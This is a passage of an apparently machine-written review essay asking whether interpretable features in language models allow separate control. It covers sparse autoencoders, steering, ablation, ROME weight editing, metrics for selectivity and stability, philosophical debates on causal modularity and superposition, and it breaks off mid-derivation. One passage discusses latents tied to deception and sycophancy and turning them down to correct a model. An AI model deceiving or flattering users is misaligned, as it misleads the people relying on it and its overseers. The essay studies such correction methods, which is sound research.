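# Do Interpretable Features Give Separate Control? Modularity in Interpretability, Steering and Model Editing

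## Features, steering and editing in language models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the recent work breaks a network's internal activity into units that each seem to represent one concept, a property a person can name, such as past tense, positive sentiment or "starts with S". Researchers also use these units to change the network's behaviour. They strengthen a unit to make a language model write about a topic more often, or remove one to rid a classifier of a bias. They also edit some of a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it states a different fact.

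Steering and editing often rely on the assumption that if a unit represents one concept, changing the unit will change that concept and little else. The claim that a unit represents one concept is about when the unit is active, but the effect of changing it also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Experiments are needed to find out how well a unit's activity predicts the effects of changing it.

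### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then updates these vectors layer by layer. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

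Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some papers call the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

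$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Since the layers only ever add, one running sum passes from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call it the residual stream, and the view of it as the network's main channel of communication goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the top, the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary.

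A researcher can also apply that final matrix at an earlier layer to see what the sum would predict there. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this in *KnowledgeDebugger* for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, with the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The first sign of South Africa came at layer 39, where "Cape" was the eighth most likely next token. At layer 42, "South" was the most likely.

In this additive design, all later layers take their input from the same sum, so whatever a researcher adds at one layer is available to all the layers above it. This makes it easy to intervene, but it also lets the effects of an intervention spread by many routes.

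### Concepts as directions

An activation is a point in a high-dimensional space. Most work on steering starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. In a classic example from 2013, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" acts as a gender direction. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) retell this example in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* and note that linearity holds in many cases but not all. Researchers call whatever represents a concept inside the model a feature, and usually take it to be a direction.

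Single neurons would be more convenient units because they can be listed, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

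The simplest way to look for the direction of a concept chosen in advance is to train a small classifier called a probe. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept, then fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use a related method that needs no labels. They run pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the target concept, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and take the main axis along which the differences vary. Between 5 and 128 examples typically suffice. They call the result a reading vector and note that it shows only that some activity in the model correlates with the concept. Testing whether the model uses that activity requires an intervention.

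### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Unlike a probe, which finds only the concepts researchers choose to look for, an SAE needs no list of concepts in advance. Each unit is called a latent. Most papers also call these units features, but the separate word is useful because a latent is a product of the autoencoder's training and may not match a feature of the model.

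The version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is typical. Given an activation $x$, the encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent can be fully off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

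Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, a vector in the same space as the activations, and the $b$ terms are constants that the SAE learns. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ in proportion, without changing the reconstruction.

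Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

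The training loss has no term for concepts or for the text the model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they can then use a latent's effect on the output as an independent check. It also means that training does not push a latent towards having a clean effect.

Latents are labelled after they are learned. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to find out what a latent stands for: look at the inputs that activate it most, or intervene with its decoder direction. With millions of latents, researchers must rely mostly on the first method, and they use language models to examine the inputs. In the procedure Ronge and colleagues describe, a second model reads samples of text that activate the latent and writes a description. It then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other texts, and the correlation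 between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score.

Some labels do very well by this standard. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' small model responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Even a label this good describes only when the latent fires, not what happens when someone changes its activation.

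### Three ways to intervene

**Adding a direction.** The commonest form of steering changes an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction for the target concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can be a reading vector, an average difference between two sets of prompts, or the decoder direction of a latent. A close variant, clamping, holds a latent at a chosen value $c$. If the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, this amounts to adding $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$.

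Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to the grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". When they clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. These demonstrations show that each latent affects its concept, but showing that it affects little else requires measuring the model's other behavior too.

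**Ablation.** To ablate a latent is to clamp it to zero, which removes its contribution:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Ablating a latent sets $f_i(x)$ to zero, so it has an effect only on texts where the latent is active, whereas an added direction acts wherever the researcher applies it. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script latent, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts share.

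Researchers can also ablate a direction $v$ by subtracting the activation's component along it, $\frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}v$. This is less selective, because it also removes whatever other features contribute along $v$.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ablated latents to make a classifier rely less on gender. The classifier was meant to tell professors from nurses, but gender predicted profession perfectly in its training data. On balanced test data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. A human judge then looked through the latents with the most influence on the classifier and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance, and accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%.

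This result supports the assumption, since removing one concept left the other usable. But the test is mild, because it involved only two concepts and a classifier that made a single two-way choice. Intervening on a model that writes free text could disturb many more properties.

**Editing weights.** Steering and ablation last only as long as the researcher keeps intervening. Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, so the model states a different fact from then on. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), by Meng and colleagues, treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. The input is a key, a vector $k$ that encodes the subject, and the output $Wk$ is a value that carries what the model recalls about that subject.

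Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. ROME first obtains a key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" by averaging the MLP's internal activity at the last token of the name over a set of short random contexts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

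where $C$ summarises how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ and the fraction cancels to leave exactly $v_*$, so the new fact is in. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, a measure of how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. The formula is the solution of a least-squares problem that disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible overall. A little is not nothing, though, and keys that overlap with that of the Space Needle receive a share of the change.

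An edit can also spill over to other facts about the same subject, because the key depends only on the subject. A question about the Space Needle's height uses the same key as a question about its city. To protect such facts, Meng and colleagues add a term to the search for $v_*$ that is meant to keep the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, but how well this works has to be tested. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), mainstream editors still find the influential components first and then alter this same second matrix in early MLP blocks.

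### Where the assumption appears

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) state the implicit assumption that if researchers can identify features for distinct concepts, then "we should be able to steer those concepts by manipulating their ...". Other authors commit to this assumption to different degrees.

Some of the plainest statements that features allow targeted control come from work on SAEs. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the results of Bricken and colleagues in 2023, it wrote, "Features also offer a targeted way to steer models." *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists "targeted model editing" as something the method could make easier, and Marks and colleagues describe their ablations as "surgically removing sensitivity to unintended signals". Bricken and colleagues are more guarded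 in the technical paper behind the announcement. They expect a good decomposition to let people change a network's behaviour predictably, but only if each latent's downstream effects agree with its label. They make control part of the definition of a good decomposition, whereas the announcement presents it as a benefit of having found one.

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues named, treats reading a model's representations as a step towards controlling it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers first locate a representation, then use that knowledge to steer the model. Zou and colleagues write that a deeper understanding of representations can be "a foundation for improved model control", but a few pages later they warn that "what is effective for reading representations may not necessarily enable controlling them".

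In knowledge editing, separateness is part of the task. Benz and colleagues define the goal as a change to the weights that encodes one new fact "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge". In an example from *ALOE* (2026), an edit to a person's birthplace should carry over to rewordings of the question but leave the answer about the person's employer unchanged. Setting this goal doesn't assume that anyone can reach it, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) writes the objective as a trade-off, with one term for the new fact and another for everything that should stay unchanged. The assumption comes from the editing method. Meng and colleagues reported that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations", and methods of this family assume that the place to change a fact is where it seems to be stored.

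By 2026 the three lines of work had enough in common for Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) to treat them as a single pipeline in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers. They credit targeted weight updates with "surgical precision" and with "minimizing collateral damage to unrelated traits". But they acknowledge in their limitations section that the field has no standard way to evaluate localisation methods, and that interventions often rely on a single such method without formal guarantees.

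Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, sycophancy, security vulnerabilities and dangerous content, though they caution against reading much into their existence alone. If each latent controls its own concept and little else, people who understand a model can also correct it precisely, for example by turning down the latent for deception while leaving the rest of the model largely unchanged. If not, the latents could still help people monitor a model, but a correction aimed at one trait might change others that nobody was watching.

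Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers use steering both as a safety tool and to confirm that they have labelled a latent correctly. A latent passes that check when steering it changes the expected concept, even if no one has checked what else changed.

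## What it means for a feature to be separate, and for a control to be separate

A latent can be separate from other latents in two ways. Its activity can track only one concept, or changing it can change only one concept. Researchers can measure how well a latent tracks a concept using only labelled texts, but to measure control they have to change the latent and check the effect on other concepts as well as the target.

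### Separateness in reading

Suppose a researcher has texts labelled for $K$ concepts and an SAE with $L$ latents. The simplest measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each concept with one latent and averages the strength of the correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \left|\,\mathrm{corr}\left(z_j, f_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|$$

Here $z_j$ is the label for concept $j$, $f_i$ is the activity of latent $i$, and $\pi(j)$ is the latent paired with concept $j$. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, uses the standard version, which pairs each concept with a different latent and chooses the pairing with the largest total. Mueller and colleagues instead give each concept its best latent. An MCC of 1 means every concept has a latent that tracks it exactly, apart from scale and sign.

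A middling MCC can mean that the latents mix concepts, that a concept is spread over many latents, or that the information is missing. To distinguish these cases, *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) extends an earlier set of three scores. It trains a probe to predict each concept from all the latents and records $R_{ij}$, latent $i$'s share in predicting concept $j$. The shares for each concept sum to 1.

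**Disentanglement** is about latents. For latent $i$, it is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

A latent scores 1 if it helps predict only one concept, and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. With four concepts, a latent with 90% of its importance on one and 10% on another scores 0.77. The overall score is the average across latents, weighted by their importance.

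**Completeness** is about concepts. For concept $j$, it is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

The score is 1 if a single latent makes the entire contribution and 0 if every latent contributes equally. It depends on the size of the dictionary because the logarithm has base $L$, the number of latents. A concept split evenly over ten latents scores 0.67 in a dictionary of a thousand and 0.83 in a dictionary of a million, although controlling it would involve ten latents in both cases.

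**Informativeness** is how well the probe predicts the concept from all the latents together. **Explicitness** is how simple the probe can be and still predict the concept well. Eastwood and colleagues plot the probe's error against its capacity, and explicitness is high if even low-capacity probes have low error.

Good scores on informativeness and explicitness are fairly weak evidence of separate units. If the concepts are mixed linearly so that every unit holds the same amount of information about each, disentanglement is zero, but a linear probe can still recover them all perfectly. Larger representations also tend to score higher on both measures, so an SAE with thousands of latents starts with an advantage. Eastwood and colleagues compared autoencoders with between 5 and 500 units on images with seven known factors. Informativeness rose from 0.75 with the smallest to 1.0 with the largest,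 and explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the latents are the concepts, up to order and sign, if all four scores are perfect, the probe is linear, and there are exactly as many latents as concepts. An SAE nearly always has far more latents than anyone has labels for, so in practice the scores can support that conclusion but can't prove it.

These metrics can also be wrong in ways that matter for language models. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) built representations by formula instead of training them, so that any misleading score had to come from the metric. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 for a representation in which every unit mixed several factors. Correlation also lowered disentanglement scores, even for representations that had recovered every factor. Disentanglement stayed perfect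 when a representation had lost nine out of ten factors, because the score doesn't count factors that no unit predicts.

A large number of latents also inflates MCC, since the best match among many random candidates will correlate fairly well with a concept by chance. According to Joshi and colleagues, the MCC of latents that have nothing to do with the concepts grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log L / n}$, where $L$ is the number of latents and $n$ is the number of texts. A million random latents and a thousand texts would give an MCC of about 0.17. Mueller and colleagues avoid much of this inflation by choosing each concept's latent on training sentences, then computing the correlation on separate test sentences in which the concepts do not correlate with each other.

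### Separateness in control

To measure control, a researcher steers with the latent for concept $i$ and records $S_{ij}$, the resulting change in concept $j$. Mueller and colleagues read the change from a probe on the model's final layer, as a change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. They then define two scores:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |S_{ji}|}$$

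A latent has high selectivity if it moves its own concept much more than it moves any other concept. A concept has high independence if its own latent moves it much more than other concepts' latents do.

Both sums leave out the target, so the scores have no upper limit. A score of 1 means that the off-target effects add up to as much as the on-target effect, which is far from perfect. The sums include every value of every other concept, but skip the other values of the same concept, because making a text more like science has to make it less like news. The test has two values for voice, two for tense, three for sentiment and four for domain. For a latent that stands for positive sentiment, the sum has eight terms, and a selectivity of 1 means that the average side effect is an eighth of the intended effect. Adding another concept to the test can lower the score but never raise it, so the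 mean selectivities that Mueller and colleagues report, between 0.25 and 0.84, can't be compared with scores from a larger or smaller test.

Additivity is about moving two latents together. It holds if, for any concept $k$,

$$\Delta_k(i \text{ and } j) = \Delta_k(i) + \Delta_k(j)$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change in concept $k$. Mueller and colleagues call this disjointness. Whether it holds depends on the scale. Suppose each of two latents adds 2 to the log-odds of a concept that starts at a probability of 50%. Either one alone raises the probability to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The effects add up exactly in log-odds and not at all in probabilities, where the sum would be above 100%. Mueller and colleagues use log-odds for this reason.

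Stability is about contexts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, adds a latent's decoder direction at the last token of many texts, including some on which the latent is normally off. For each text $i$, the change in the scores of all possible next tokens is a vector $\Delta_i$. Stability is the average cosine between these vectors and their mean:

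$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(\Delta_i, \bar{\Delta}\right)$$

Duan also defines a version that takes the absolute value of each cosine, and uses it as the main measure for selecting latents that steer cleanly. The difference matters for control. If a latent pushes three quarters of texts towards positive sentiment and the rest equally hard towards negative sentiment, its stability is 0.5 with signs and a perfect 1 without them. Neither version measures strength, so a latent can score 1 even if it pushes one text ten times as hard as another.

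Unlike Mueller and colleagues, Duan measures side effects with "collateral spread", which counts how many latents in a later layer change by more than a threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the output. This needs no labels, so it can detect changes in properties that nobody thought to test, but it counts a change in an unimportant latent the same as a change in an important one. A latent can score well on selectivity, by contrast, because the concept it disturbs was not among those tested.

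### Perfect reading without selective control

None of the reading scores depends on what the later layers do with a latent. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one latent, with activity $a$, tracks how formal a prompt is, and another, with activity $b$, tracks how polite it is. Both are perfect, and the two concepts vary independently in the test texts. MCC is 1, and so are all four of Eastwood and colleagues' scores. The later layers then produce a reply whose formality $A$ and politeness $B$ are

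$$A = a, \qquad B = b + 0.6a$$

| Intervention | Change in $A$ | Change in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ by 2 | +2 | +1.2 |
| Raise $b$ by 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Raise both by 2 | +2 | +3.2 |

The selectivity of the formality latent is $2/1.2$, or 1.67, and more than a third of its total effect is on politeness. Control is therefore not selective, even though reading is as separate as it could be. Raising both latents raises $B$ by 3.2, the sum of 1.2 and 2, so the effects are perfectly additive. They are also perfectly stable, since the 0.6 is the same in every text.

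The example also shows why selectivity and independence need separate scores. Formality is fully independent because only its own latent affects it, even though that latent is not selective. Politeness has a selective latent but is not fully independent, because another latent also affects it.

This sort of side effect is fairly harmless once measured. Raising $a$ by 2 and lowering $b$ by 1.2 makes the reply more formal without changing its politeness. With more concepts, the same correction requires inverting the matrix of effects. It works only because the effects are additive and stable, so those properties are valuable even where selectivity is poor.

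Suppose the second equation is instead $B = b + ab$, and both latents start at zero in a text. Raising $a$ by 2 does not change $B$, so the formality latent looks selective. But raising both by 2 gives $B = 6$, whereas the separate effects add up to 2. In a text where $b$ is already 3, raising $a$ by 2 raises $B$ by 6. A test that moves the latents one at a time from a single starting point would miss this interaction. It appears as a failure of additivity when the researcher moves both latents, and as a failure of stability when the second is already active in the text.

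### Modularity in causal theory

Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about separate control, which they usually call modularity, long before anyone steered a language model. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, holds that for something to be a mechanism, it must be possible in principle to change one part's behavior independently of the others.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built the idea into a formal theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, Pearl writes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable:

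$$X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)$$

$Pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, and $U_i$ for everything outside the model. Each equation is a separate mechanism, and it must be possible to disrupt one without disrupting the rest. Intervening on $X_i$ means replacing its equation with $X_i = x_i$ and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as $do(X_i = x_i)$.

Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose $Z$ causes both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ has no influence on $Y$. Someone who observes $X$ learns something about $Y$, because both depend on $Z$. Someone who sets $X$ cuts its link to $Z$, and $Y$ stays as it was:

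$$P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y)$$

A probe learns how well a latent predicts a concept, but steering depends on how the concept changes when the latent is moved. A latent may predict a concept very well only because both have a common cause earlier in the network, in which case moving the latent would not affect the concept.

The related principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that different mechanisms "neither influence nor inform each other", as Mueller and colleagues put it. They suggest that steering can test this principle, which seems a little too strong. In the formality example, setting $a$ doesn't change the equation for $B$, so the system is modular in Pearl's sense. The value of $B$ still changes, because $a$ is one of its causes. Modularity requires the mechanisms to stay the same under an intervention, whereas selectivity requires this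 of the other concepts' values. A latent with poor selectivity may therefore be part of a modular system in which one concept influences another.

Poor selectivity may also mean that the intervention was not clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditions, from work by Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, that an intervention on $X$ must meet to test whether $X$ causes $Y$. One is that the intervention must not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$. Adding a vector to the residual stream breaks this condition whenever the vector overlaps with the direction of some other concept. A cleaner vector would help in that case, but it would not help with the formality latent, because formality itself causes the side effect. A selectivity score is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether to look for a better direction.

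The distinction between variables and mechanisms also separates steering from knowledge editing. Steering sets a variable, and it easily meets Pearl's requirement, at least for individual numbers, because a researcher can overwrite any activation in a network without changing the weights. Editing changes a mechanism, and a method such as ROME changes one matrix that serves many facts. Whether the mechanism for one fact can change without changing the mechanisms for the others is an open question, and it is much closer to the one the philosophers were asking.

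### Does modularity generally hold?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that not all causal systems are modular. In a modular system, every effect has a cause of its own, which can push it to any value in its range whatever the other effects are doing. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) gives a toaster as a counterexample. Heat expands a sensor, the sensor closes a circuit, and a solenoid pulls the catch that holds the lever. The lever then moves the rack and also breaks the circuit. Nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact, because bolts fix the rack to the lever.

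Cartwright counts the bolts as part of the toaster's design, so she rejects the objection that they are themselves a cause of the rack's movement. They explain why this toaster obeys the causal laws it does, but they are not one of the causes at work inside it. She adds that if modularity were universal, nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse, and it seems odd for a theory of causation to rule that out. She suspects that people hold the doctrine out of wishful thinking, because modular systems are much easier to study.

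Cartwright also discusses two defences of modularity. Daniel Hausman points out that two effects of one cause rarely share all their causes, since different things can help or disturb each effect. She replies that a disturbance often breaks the link between cause and effect altogether, whereas modularity needs something that adds to the cause in a controlled way. Pearl argues that statements about what would have happened are ambiguous without modularity. She replies that any rule that always gives a yes-or-no answer would remove the ambiguity just as well.

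The longest exchange was about Hausman and Woodward's (1999) argument, in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects must also accept the causal Markov condition. Roughly, this means that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give you more information about it. After criticism from Cartwright, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their proof and rebuilt it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, called the proof invalid. So did *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), which adds that a different formulation of modularity would make the proof valid, though perhaps not very informative.

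The outcome of this dispute matters little for language models, because even if most causal systems are modular, the concepts in a particular model might be bolted together like the lever and the rack. Only an experiment can settle that. But the dispute is a reason to be careful with causal Bayesian networks. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl prove that a definition of these networks based on modularity is equivalent to the standard one. Anyone who draws such a network with concepts as its nodes has therefore already assumed that the concepts are modular.

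Cartwright also points out that taking a medicine can affect recovery through the patient's expectations as well as through the drug. Researchers handle this by giving the control group something that looks the same and comparing the two groups, so they don't need a way to give the drug that leaves expectations untouched. To use a cause, you need to know what effects it has by other routes, but those effects don't have to be zero. Lowering $b$ to cancel the side effect of $a$ relies on the same reasoning.

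Separateness can also be a matter of degree. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon described systems as nearly decomposable if the interactions between their parts are weak compared with those inside each part, but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out within each room, but differences between rooms last much longer. Each room is therefore almost independent of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their average temperatures.

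Near-decomposability is more realistic to expect of a neural network than strict modularity, and this affects how to test for separate control. If side effects are weak but accumulate over layers and over the tokens of a long answer, a test that measures only the next token will make control seem more separate than it is.

### The argument from reading to control

Getting from separate features to separate control takes five premises:

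1. Concepts have separate directions in the model's activations.
2. The units that the method finds match the concepts one to one.
3. The unit that registers a concept also drives the model's use of it.
4. Moving the unit leaves other concepts alone.
5. Moving it does the same in new contexts.

MCC and the DCI-ES scores bear on premises 1 and 2, the on-target effect $S_{ii}$ on premise 3, selectivity and independence on premise 4, and stability on premise 5. In the formality example, every premise is true except premise 4.

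Researchers don't always distinguish the premises. Mueller and colleagues describe two assumptions behind common practice. The first is that a linear function of the activations gives each value of each concept, which is close to premise 1. They tested this with probes, and each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. The second is that one dimension is enough to "represent and control" a concept. This combines premises 2 and 3, although a unit could represent a concept without controlling it.

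The number of premises a researcher needs depends on the kind of control they want. Premise 3 is enough if they only want more of a concept, regardless of side effects. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge demonstration would have worked just as well if many other things had also changed.

A researcher needs premises 3 and 4 to change one concept and little else on the kind of text they have tested. Premise 2 is convenient but not essential. If three latents share a concept, the researcher can move all three, and a direction computed from pairs of contrasting prompts doesn't depend on a dictionary. If premise 4 fails, the researcher can instead rely on the side effects being known and additive, as they were with formality and politeness.

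Removing a concept is harder than adding it. If ten latents represent a concept, turning up one may well be enough to make the model express it, but ablating one leaves the other nine in place. Removal therefore requires premises 3 and 4, along with either a full list of the latents involved or at least the part of premise 2 that completeness measures.

Any control that has to work on untested texts also needs premise 5, and this includes most uses in safety. For example, a developer would need premises 2 to 5 to suppress deception in a model that millions of people use, because suppressing deception is a removal and has to work on prompts that no one foresaw.

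Knowledge editing has its own versions of the last three premises. The weights where a fact seems to be stored must be the right ones to change (premise 3), the edit must leave other facts unchanged (premise 4), and the model must also give the new answer when the question is reworded (premise 5).

A researcher needs the whole chain only to trust a label without testing the intervention. Someone who measures a direction's effects can ignore premises 1 and 2, because they can see whether the control works without knowing why. But the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million latents, so checking each one against even a hundred concepts would take 3.4 billion measurements for every context.

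## Superposition: what happens when overlapping features are moved

The first premise is that concepts have separate directions in a model's activations. "Separate" could mean distinct, or it could mean orthogonal (at right angles), so that moving along one direction leaves the position along the others unchanged. Orthogonal directions would make separate control easy, but a space can have only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and moving the activation along one of these also moves it along another.

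The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weak evidence of such overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show why, using an example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal, so a researcher can still steer either feature without moving the other.

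### A small model with too few dimensions

The usual explanation of why training produces overlapping directions comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then rebuild them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^\top h + b\right)$$

Each feature value $f_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$.

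Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear case, representing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than the overlap adds to the second, so the network represents the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

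With the ReLU, the number of features a network represents depends on how often they are active. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two antipodal pairs (features pointing in opposite directions). At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

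An antipodal pair shows why rarity helps. Suppose two features are each on with probability $p$ and off otherwise, and a network stores them in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. It reads the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are right unless both features are on, when they cancel out. Shi and colleagues calculate an expected error of $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that keeps one feature and drops the other. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the expected errors are 0.005 and 0.05.

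To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all others has dimensionality 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5.

Sharing a dimension does little harm to the network, but it matters a lot for steering. Adding 1 to $h$ when both features are off turns on the first and leaves the second at zero, so control looks perfectly selective. Adding 1 when the second feature is on moves $h$ from −1 to 0, which erases that feature. A test on texts without the second feature would miss this side effect. The side effect would be harmless if the two concepts were opposites, such as past and present tense, but the toy networks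 paired features that never occurred together, and such features need not be opposites in meaning.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Antipodal pairs, at least, also appear in SAEs trained on language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Many of these latents formed pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE used two latents to cover one line.

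### How far a push spreads

Suppose an activation is a sum of features, $h = \sum_k f_k w_k$, and every direction has length 1. The simplest way to read feature $j$ is to project the activation onto its direction:

$$r_j = w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{k \neq j} f_k \cos\theta_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the two directions, and the sum is the interference from other features. Now steer with feature $i$ by adding $\alpha w_i$:

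$$r_j' = w_j \cdot (h + \alpha w_i) = r_j + \alpha \cos\theta_{ij}$$

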